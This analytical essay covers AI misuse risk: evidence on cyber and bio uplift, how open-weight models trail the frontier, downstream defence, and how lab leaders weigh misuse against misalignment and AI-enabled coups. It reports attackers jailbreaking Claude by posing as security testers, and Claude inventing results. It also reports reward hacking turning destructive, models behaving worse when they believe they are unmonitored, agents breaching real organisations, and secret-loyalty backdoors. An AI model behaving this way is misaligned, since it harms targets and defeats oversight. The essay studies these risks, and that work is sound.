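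In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. AI may therefore help a capable team more than it helps a beginner, who can't tell which answers are wrong.

The wording of the threshold affects whether a model is judged to meet it. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 originally referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic changed this to replacing world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, and called the change a clarification. The new threshold looks harder to reach, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. Anthropic's June comments on Mythos 5 would have been harder to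 reconcile with the old wording.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2 either. MCNAIR notes how much that conclusion depends on labour-intensive evaluations that outsiders would struggle to repeat.

### Labour

Skilled attackers are instead limited by time. An agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, can do much of their work.

The best-known case is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, was using its programming agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each operation. The attackers got Claude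 to do this by disguising the work as defensive testing for a legitimate security company.

Security researchers questioned this account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other companies look for the same attackers, so nobody outside Anthropic could check its account. Dan Tentler, a security specialist, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. The 80 to 90% figure is also hard to interpret, because ordinary software has long automated much of an attacker's routine work and the few decisions people made may have been the hardest part.

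Anthropic reported that Claude overstated and sometimes invented results, so the attackers had to check its work. The company had a commercial reason to make its models and monitoring look impressive, but less reason to invent a case in which its product had helped spies. The campaign probably happened, but how autonomous it was is uncertain.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a controlled test in which models carry out a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

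AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the new version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could be luck, but models from two companies had now completed an attack that none could complete before April 2026.

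The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because Mythos Preview started with network access, faced no defenders and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. Estimates for long tasks are uncertain, partly because AISI's test includes only six that take eight hours or more.

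Failed attempts matter less to an attacker who can make many of them cheaply. A full-length run of the simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so 100 runs would cost about $8,500. By AISI's estimate, 100 attempts by human experts would take 2,000 hours. Real attackers would also risk detection, but cheap labour still lets them target small organisations that were previously not worth an expert's time.

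### Breadth

A general-purpose model that helps a fraudster translate a letter can also help build a false website, answer the victims' emails and keep the accounts. Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 gives some idea of how many people are trying such things. The malware encyclopedia Malpedia lists 37 of the report's code names for threat groups, though Anthropic can only report the groups it catches.

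A system's breadth matters most when a project needs several kinds of expertise. Suppose a harmful project needs three, one person in ten has each, and having one doesn't make a person more likely to have another. Then 1 in 1,000 people has all three. A system that can supply any one of them raises the share who can cover all three to at least 1 in 100, and a system that can supply two raises it to at least 1 in 10. This is simplified, since people can also hire or recruit someone with the missing skill.

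A jagged profile limits the effect. If the system is very bad at the third skill, the person still needs that skill, however good the system is at the others. This may explain why, in Hong and colleagues' trial, AI helped people start the work and get further but didn't lead to more of them finishing it.

The same breadth makes harmful uses hard to remove without losing useful ones. According to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*, OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. This could make medicines cheaper. A robotic laboratory would also spare a malicious user some of the manual work that Hong's novices found difficult, although few could get access to one.

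### Spread

Developers can't monitor how people use open-weight models, so it matters how soon these models catch up with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the gap with an index that combines many benchmarks.

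The delay differs between fields. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the leading open models are 4 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. One of them, the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks four months after its release, but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the simulated network attack. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the delay in cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3.

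Open models with the abilities Mythos Preview had in April 2026 would appear between August and November if a delay of 4 to 7 months held for every advance. AISI warns against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large step that open models may take longer to match.

AISI's tests suggest that safeguards on open models are weak. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese model, sometimes refused a task but usually complied when AISI asked again. Open models were also cheaper. A full run of the simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though neither got as far as the best closed models.

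The delay still has value because, as AISI describes it, defenders with access to the best closed models can use the time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good models. But four months is too short for a hospital that replaces its computers every ten years to do much.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how the four changes combine. Suppose 10,000 people want to cause a particular kind of serious harm, and 1 in 1,000 of them has the skill to do it.

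| Situation | Calculation | People able to act |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10,000 × 1/1,000 | 10 |
| AI help raises the share with the skill to 1 in 100 | 10,000 × 1/100 | 100 |
| The same help, with safeguards that stop nine in ten | 100 × 1/10 | 10 |

In this example, safeguards that stop 90% of attempts only restore the original level of danger. The same arithmetic applies in every field a general system covers. With five fields and the same numbers in each, AI help raises the total from 50 to 500, and the safeguards bring it back to 50.

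The last row is slightly too optimistic. The original ten people didn't need AI, so safeguards on a model wouldn't stop them. They could stop nine in ten of the other 90, leaving 19 people in total. If an equally capable open-weight model appeared six months later, the total could return to 100.

However, the tenfold increase in skill is much larger than anything Hong and colleagues observed. Their best estimate, a 1.4-fold increase, would raise the number from 10 to 14, and the top of their interval would raise it to about 26. This comparison is rough, because they measured success at single tasks by people who had eight weeks in a laboratory with materials.

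More people could also try, since some who would never have spent years learning a skill might make an attempt if it took a weekend. The table also leaves out the effect of added labour. One person with a thousand agents can attack many targets at once. A tenfold increase in attacks is more plausible in cybersecurity, where AISI has seen models do most of the work themselves, than in biology.

### Defence after the model

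The calculation leaves out defenders, who also use AI. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. A critic in the same article considers Delangue's argument overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

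In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the best place to stop misuse is usually downstream of the model, where an attack reaches its target. A model can get the same request for a polite email with a link from a company or a fraudster, because the difference lies in what happens after the email is sent. A mail provider can see that the same message has gone to 100,000 strangers and that the link leads to a fake bank website.

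They also doubt that governments could keep powerful models out of the wrong hands for long, and think that trying would make society depend on a few companies never failing. Open models catch up after a short delay, which supports the first point. Downstream defences also work against attackers who use no AI, so in the illustration these defences could stop some of the original ten people.

However, downstream defences can be too slow. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. A published fix shows an attacker where the weakness was, and AI shortens the time needed to exploit it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could respond by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them. Because that remedy is also downstream, the finding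 supports faster defences more than it supports relying on the model's safeguards.

Biological attacks require physical materials, which gives defenders more places to intervene. The United States has introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts have praised with reservations. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up research on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that RAND considers no single safeguard enough and recommends restricting access to models, screening materials, detecting misuse and preparing a response.

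### When one attack is too many

Banks and mail providers can learn from each fraud that gets through, but Shah and colleagues argue that for some attacks even the first case would be unacceptable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses an extreme version of this problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colour. So far most have been beneficial or mixed, but there could be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In his main example, nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make from ordinary materials. Among billions of people there are always a few who would use such a weapon, and no city could defend itself against all of them.

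Bostrom concludes that a world with such a technology could survive only by stopping attacks before they happen. This would require something close to constant surveillance of everyone, and a global authority that could act when a single country failed to. He recognises that both would be dangerous, since a tyrant could use them too. He presents such a technology, which he calls a "black ball", as a hypothesis and does not claim that anyone has found one.

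The disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor depends on the kind of harm. Suppose each person able to carry out an attack has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one attack that year is about 10% with 10 such people (1 − 0.99¹⁰), 17% with 19, and 63% with 100. Fraud losses would be somewhat larger with 19 criminals than with 10. For an attack that could kill millions, even a 10% yearly chance would be intolerable.

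Whether AI will ever make such an attack easy is an empirical question, and laboratory evidence so far suggests that mid-2025 models do not make it easy for beginners. Vaccines, wastewater monitoring and controls on DNA orders could also keep a biological attack from becoming one that nobody can survive. Bostrom's argument is therefore a reason to keep protecting the few most dangerous capabilities in the model as well as maintaining downstream defences, even if doing so extends that protection by only a few months.

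### Dangers that could come before AGI

None of this requires AGI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues list several dangerous kinds of AI, including "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could carry out complex campaigns against critical infrastructure such as power grids. Either could be unable to remember previous conversations and fail at half of what a well-educated adult can do.

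Cyberwarfare AI seems closer. The newer Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulation involving the technology that runs industrial equipment. The simulation had no active defenders, so this result is far from showing that a model could shut down a real power grid. But the models that GTG-1002 used in 2025 were already useful to professional spies, and they came from the same period as GPT-5, which scored 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure of AGI.

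There is less evidence for Pandemic AI, and some of it comes from specialised systems. In August 2026, Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI models trained on genomes had helped design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, not people. Experts did this work, and it has a possible medical use. A government that watched only for AGI would overlook such models, just as it would have overlooked Urbina and colleagues' drug-discovery model.

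General and specialised systems can also work together. A general-purpose agent that could operate a specialised biology model and explain its output would remove one reason Urbina and colleagues' demonstration needed experts. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* similarly describes the immediate danger as agents reducing the practical barriers between wanting to do harm and being able to. It also notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project or making a dangerous pathogen by itself.

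## Why some laboratory leaders put misuse first, and who disagrees

In June 2025, CNN reporters Eadicicco and Stewart wrote that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was "most concerned" about the misuse of AGI (*Google's DeepMind CEO says there are bigger risks to worry about*). The phrase is theirs, not his, and they used it to contrast misuse with unemployment, which worried him less. They also described a second worry, a lack of guardrails to keep autonomous systems under control. Hassabis called both risks "important, challenging ones" but did not say that misuse was the worse of the two.

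Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did say that a month later. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, usually lists loss of control first. He worries more about governments and other powerful organisations misusing AI than about terrorists misusing it.

### Hassabis from 2025 to 2026

Hassabis had named the same two dangers that spring, in the same order. When Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, asked him for the worst case, he described "the two issues I worry about most". The first was that bad actors, from individuals to rogue nations, would use the technology to do harm. The second was whether people could stay in charge of systems that act on their own and improve themselves. He said nobody yet knows enough to put a number on the risk that AI systems would try to seize power, since eminent researchers disagree about it.

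According to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, a February 2025 interview, Demis Hassabis thought the spread of open-source AI made it harder to stop bad actors from repurposing a general technology. In December, he told an Axios event that cyberattacks on energy and water systems were "probably almost already happening now", though perhaps not yet with very sophisticated AI. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* quotes him calling infrastructure "the most obvious vulnerable vector".

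In 2026, he talked more about how fast the companies were moving. At Davos in January, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he again mentioned bad actors first. But he also said that keeping AI safe was a "very tractable" technical problem if researchers had enough time, and that a slightly slower pace might be good. At a summit in India the next month, he named both dangers again. Bloomberg's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation* quotes in full his remark about the second danger, autonomous systems doing things their designers didn't intend.

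In a conversation at Stanford University (McDowell, 2026), the university's president asked Hassabis whether AI companies should regulate themselves. Hassabis answered partly by describing the race between them as a prisoners' dilemma, in which a company that takes longer to make its product safe loses ground to one that doesn't. He said he would have preferred to build AGI in a shared research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if that meant AGI arrived ten years later.

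In an essay published in July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind warned of cyber, biological and nuclear threats, and also of agents that learn to get around safeguards or hide their intentions. He proposed an American standards body that would test advanced models for up to 30 days before release and could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became severe (TechRadar, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*).

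Hassabis has hardly changed the order in which he names the two dangers, but in 2026 he said more about how fast companies were building the technology. That makes it harder to say that he puts misuse first, because a slower pace would help with both dangers.

### Altman's three dangers

In January 2023, Altman told the newsletter StrictlyVC that the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us", but that in the short term he worried more about "an accidental misuse case". The phrase is confusing because safety researchers now define misuse as deliberate. He was contrasting it with an AI that wakes up and decides to be evil, so the remark shows that he doubted the science-fiction version of the danger, but not that he was most worried about malicious people. In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that compared the risk of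 extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but didn't mention how AI might cause it.

Altman gave a clearer ranking in July 2025, when a member of the audience at a banking conference asked what kept him up at night. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025) records three "scary categories":

- A "bad guy" gets superintelligence before the rest of the world has a system powerful enough to defend itself. Altman's example is an enemy of the United States that uses it to design a biological weapon, take down the power grid or steal everyone's money.
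- People lose control of an AI system that, for instance, doesn't want them to turn it off. He called this "less of a concern to me than the first category", though very grave if it happened.
- AI systems "accidentally take over the world" without any malice, because people come to rely on advice that they can't understand. A president might find that he could never do better than to follow the model's recommendation.

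Altman seems to have become more worried about the third danger. The summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview from October, lists "why accidental AI persuasion worries him more than intentional takeover" among its topics. This ranks a form of the third danger above the second, but doesn't show where he now ranks misuse. He was still warning about misuse in 2026. Briefly's *Behind the Curtain*, an extract from an Axios column, quotes him as expecting significant cyber threats within a year and saying that terrorist groups could use models to try to create new pathogens.

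### Amodei's two kinds of misuse

At Davos, Amodei asked first how people could keep highly autonomous systems under control, then how to stop individuals, and then states, from misusing them. He went on to the economic effects and to dangers nobody has thought of yet. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published a few days later, takes the risks in much the same order. The order of the chapters isn't a ranking, but after discussing misuse by terrorists and other small groups, he writes that people should worry, "likely substantially more so", about powerful organisations using AI to seize or hold on to power.

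Within the first kind of misuse, Amodei worries by far the most about biology, because an attack could kill millions and is hard to defend against. Criminals and spies already use AI for cyberattacks, but he spends much less time on these because they are less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up. In his review *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged the essay entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before.

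The three men mean different things by misuse. Altman's main example is a hostile country with a superintelligence, Hassabis's is anyone who uses a general technology to do harm, and Amodei distinguishes lone killers from dictators. A measure against one can be useless against another. For example, checking customers' identities might stop a lone killer, but it would not stop a government that trains its own models.

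### The case for putting misuse first

None of the three sets out a complete argument for dealing with misuse before other dangers, but their statements suggest one:

1. Some people already want to do great harm.
2. Predicting what they would do with a powerful tool requires no new theory about the motives of machines.
3. They can start before AGI exists.
4. When a developer releases a capability widely, it reaches all of them at once.

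Amodei gives the fullest support for the first premise. He cites Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who sent bombs by post and avoided capture for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. He also cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious disease, which Amodei attributes to a lack of ability.

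He thinks the public is safer than the number of violent people would suggest, because skill and the wish to kill rarely go together. Someone who could make a biological weapon has probably spent years in education and has a career to lose. Suppose again that 10,000 people want to do serious harm. If one in 1,000 of them has the skill, ten can act, but if people with that motive are ten times less likely to have the skill, only one can. An AI system that gave everyone the skill would let all 10,000 act.

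Amodei also raises what he considers the best objection, that people who want to kill and are able to may still not attack. A biological weapon might infect the person who makes it, can't easily be aimed at chosen victims, and would take months of patient work even with an AI system's help, so many of the 10,000 would give up. He answers that some terrorists are patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were, and that one successful attack would be enough. But he would bet that an attack won't happen as soon as it becomes widely possible. His case depends more on how many people an attack could kill than on how often anyone would try.

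The second premise was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Fraud, sabotage and terrorism were already familiar then, while the idea that a machine might act against its makers rested largely on theory and laboratory experiments. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations without anyone asking them to. Researchers can know that this happens without having a complete theory of why.

There is good evidence for the third premise, especially in computer crime. At the banking conference, Altman said it terrified him that some banks still let customers move large sums after identifying themselves by voice, which AI can already imitate. But misaligned behaviour has also started before AGI, so timing is a weaker reason to put misuse first than it seems. The premise also doesn't support Altman's own ranking, because the misuse he puts first requires superintelligence.

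The fourth premise is true of open weights. Hassabis told Perrigo that once a model is open, "the whole world can use it for anything". The premise is less true of a model that people can only reach through its developer's service. It also applies to defenders, who get the same capability at the same time. Hassabis fears that too many people will have a capable system, while Altman's first danger is almost the opposite, that an attacker will have a system nobody else has. Altman's remedy would presumably include giving capable systems to many defenders.

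Who is right depends on whether attackers or defenders benefit more from the same technology. In cybersecurity, defenders can use a model to find a weakness, fix it and send the fix to millions of computers. Amodei thinks biology favours the attacker, because a disease spreads by itself, while health services have to detect it, develop a vaccine and organise treatment for a whole population. If so, wide release could be sensible for many cyber capabilities but reckless for the most dangerous biological ones.

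Together, the premises make a good case that misuse is the danger people understand best and one of the first they will face. They don't show that it is the worst danger, because they don't compare it with the others.

### Misalignment before misuse

A person can misuse a system only if it does what the person wants. The hostile country in Altman's scenario would have to be able to direct its superintelligence, and Amodei opens his chapter on terrorism by supposing that the problem of control has been solved. Anyone who thinks the control problem won't be solved therefore has reason to put misalignment first.

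Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take this position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems through training and don't design their motives. Evolution favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food, which left people with a taste for sweetness that they now satisfy with sweeteners containing no energy. Training could likewise leave an AI system with drives that nobody chose and that looked right only during training. A superintelligence acting on those drives would have a use for the resources people depend on and a reason to stop anyone from interfering. Its makers would not survive to learn from the failure. On this view, it hardly matters whether a dictator or a conscientious company builds the system.

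Amodei rejects the claim that theory alone shows such an outcome to be inevitable, or even probable. He thinks people who make this claim mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof and assume that a system will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are more complicated, with a range of humanlike personalities learned from human writing. In the LessWrong discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology*, one contributor replies that single-mindedness is a "carefully argued conclusion" rather than a hidden assumption, and that a system with complicated goals could still pursue them ruthlessly.

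Evidence from present models can't settle this, because the disagreement is about how behaviour changes as systems become more capable. Amodei observes that models act more coherently as they take on longer tasks, which could make either a helpful or a harmful personality more persistent.

He does accept a weaker form of the argument, that training can go wrong in many unforeseen ways and that some of the results could be persistent and destructive. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then began behaving destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because that would help them find flaws in the tasks. Few people would have predicted either the problem or the solution.

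Tests may also miss such behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers altered a model's internal state to make it believe that nobody was testing it, it behaved worse. Amodei also doubts that well-behaved AI systems could reliably restrain bad ones, because companies train their models in similar ways and the same fault could affect many of them.

The incidents of 2026 are the best new evidence for putting misalignment first. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in the same month the Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. These cases show that developers can lose control of systems well short of superintelligence, and that vetting customers would not have helped. They don't show that the systems wanted power, since OpenAI's agents seem to have been trying to find out how an evaluation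 was scored.

Yoshua Bengio has changed his research because of the danger. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. Developers could use it to check whether an agent's next action was dangerous and, if so, block it. The paper gives both misuse and loss of control as reasons to worry about AI agents, but the proposal mainly addresses loss of control. A poisoner could still use a truthful system that predicted the effects of chemicals, so Bengio's design would also need safeguards against misuse.

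### Laboratory leaders as possible misusers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, focuses on a different danger, the use of AI to take over a country. Anyone attempting this has so far needed many other people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak a plan or fail to carry it out. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could seize power without them. Gubrud had already described a military that would act on command without refusal in 1997, although he was thinking of wars between states.

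Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- **Open loyalty to a leader:** a head of state replaces officers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal.
- **Secret loyalty:** someone inside an AI company trains a model to serve that person's interests while appearing to serve everyone. If the model helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and they might end up running a country's army.
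- **Exclusive access:** a few people control far more capable systems than anyone else and use them to plan a takeover, develop weapons or outwit their opponents.

The heads of AI companies and their senior staff are best placed to use the last two. A discussion of misuse that covers only customers leaves them out, and so does the definition of misuse as something done against the developer's wishes.

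Amodei lists the potential offenders in order of severity: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He admits that naming AI companies is awkward for him. He writes that they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure but could use their products to manipulate hundreds of millions of users. He suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. He also fears that a handful of people could operate an army of drones.

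The argument for ranking this danger first is that its effects might be permanent. A country can recover from a terrorist attack, but a government with perfect surveillance and an obedient automated army might never lose power. Amodei isn't sure nuclear weapons would still deter such a government from attacking others, because AI might find hidden submarines or disable warning systems. Even if several AI powers held each other in check, each could still oppress its own population.

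However, nobody has yet used AI to carry out a coup, and the full version of that scenario requires systems that can replace most of an army or a government. A cyberattack on a hospital requires far less capable systems. Davidson and his co-authors describe a danger that may be larger but is probably further away, so ranking the two depends on how much weight one gives to scale and to timing.

The remedies also conflict. To stop terrorists, a company might limit its strongest model to a few trusted users, but that creates the exclusive access that makes a coup easier. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions that can check each other, and inspecting models for secret loyalties. For example, a legislature, a court and an independent laboratory could have access to a model that the public could not use.

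Amodei's policy has a similar tension. He wants democracies to arm themselves with AI and deny advanced chips to China, which would concentrate the technology in a few countries and companies. He also wants firm limits on what democratic governments do with it, including a ban on mass surveillance and propaganda at home. It is uncertain whether such limits would hold under pressure. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained a promise that DeepMind's technology would never be put to military use. By 2025, Perrigo reports, Google had dropped that promise and was selling DeepMind's AI to armed forces. Hassabis denied that he had compromised, saying that the world had become more dangerous and democratic values could no longer be taken for granted. He may be right about the world, but the example shows that a company's promise offers little protection when its leaders think circumstances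 have changed.

### Harms that people already suffer

Other critics think that talk of superintelligence distracts from the damage AI is already doing. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made this argument in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. They said the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored the exploitation of workers, the use of people's data without consent, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose how they built their systems and make it clear when media was synthetic.

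This view has the advantage of requiring no forecasts. Eadicicco and Stewart mention sexual deepfakes made without the victims' consent and hackers who imitated the voices of American officials. These cases have identifiable victims, and investigators can find out who was responsible.

Both examples are also misuse. Someone who puts present harms first can therefore agree with Altman that malicious people are the main problem but object to his choice of a stolen superintelligence as the example. Other present harms involve no malicious user. If a company's hiring software rejects qualified women, or a teenager can't make a decision without asking ChatGPT, vetting customers won't help. Altman himself described such reliance on ChatGPT as common among young people, and called it bad and dangerous.

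Putting present harms first is riskier when the first serious case of a future harm would be a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. But the two concerns can support each other. Amodei points to "disturbing negligence" by some companies over models that sexualise children, and doubts they will handle future dangers any better. A company's response to present harms is some of the best evidence of how it would respond to larger ones.

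### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Warnings about bad actors can be good for an AI company's business. They imply that its product is extremely powerful and that customers are to blame for any harm. They also support restricting competing open models and keeping the best models behind a paid service, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic make much of their money. Large companies can meet expensive safety rules more easily than new companies can.

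Several commentators have made similar charges. The Guardian's *OpenAI CEO tells Federal Reserve confab that entire job categories will disappear* (2025) said that Altman described hostile nations using AI as a weapon of mass destruction while presenting his company as indispensable. Quartz described Amodei's essay as a warning delivered "from a podium built out of venture capital". Hassabis partly agrees with the critics. He said at Stanford that some of his peers sounded far too certain, and that there might be "ulterior motives behind some of that messaging, raising money, other things".

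UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* makes a more specific criticism, that Amodei treats the commercial race as a force of nature rather than a choice that leaders like him have made. The moderator at Davos made nearly the same point to him. When he said he wished the world had Hassabis's longer timeline, she replied, "you could just slow down". He answered that rival countries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and the two of them could work something out.

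His answer is partly convincing, because a company that stopped alone would lose money and influence, and others would probably continue. But he also makes his restraint depend on a policy that would handicap his Chinese competitors, and he doesn't explain why American companies couldn't agree to slow down a little before that policy is in place.

Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the charge of self-interest and sees Amodei as someone who feels obliged to describe what he thinks is coming. But outsiders can't verify a person's motives, and a warning can be both profitable and true. It is more useful to look at which of the leaders' proposals would go against their own interests.

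Some of the measures Amodei supports go against Anthropic's commercial interests. He writes that the programs that block requests about biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and that a competitor could save money by leaving them out. He also supported laws in California and New York that make large developers disclose their safety practices but exempt smaller companies, whereas a firm trying to keep out newcomers would want the rules to cover them too. Export controls on chips, by contrast, would do little harm to Anthropic and a great deal to its Chinese rivals.

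The strongest reply to the charge came in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Hassabis had proposed a testing body in July, so all three leaders had now backed outside scrutiny and some way of slowing down.

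The leaders' proposals would also affect their own companies, which counts against the idea that they only want to restrict other people. An evaluator inside a company could discover things its managers would prefer to keep quiet, and every month of delay costs revenue. But a slowdown agreed among the leading companies could also preserve their lead, especially if the agreement restricted open models. Competition authorities would normally be suspicious of rivals who agreed to limit what they produce. Hassabis's testing body would get most of its money from the industry it was supposed to check, and TechRadar doubts that it could easily be independent.

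Evaluators who examine only the finished model can test whether it helps a terrorist or deceives its users, but they may not find out that a senior employee has trained a secret loyalty into it. To detect that, they would need access to the training process and records of who had used the most powerful internal systems. They would also need the right to report to someone other than the chief executive, who might be the person they suspect.
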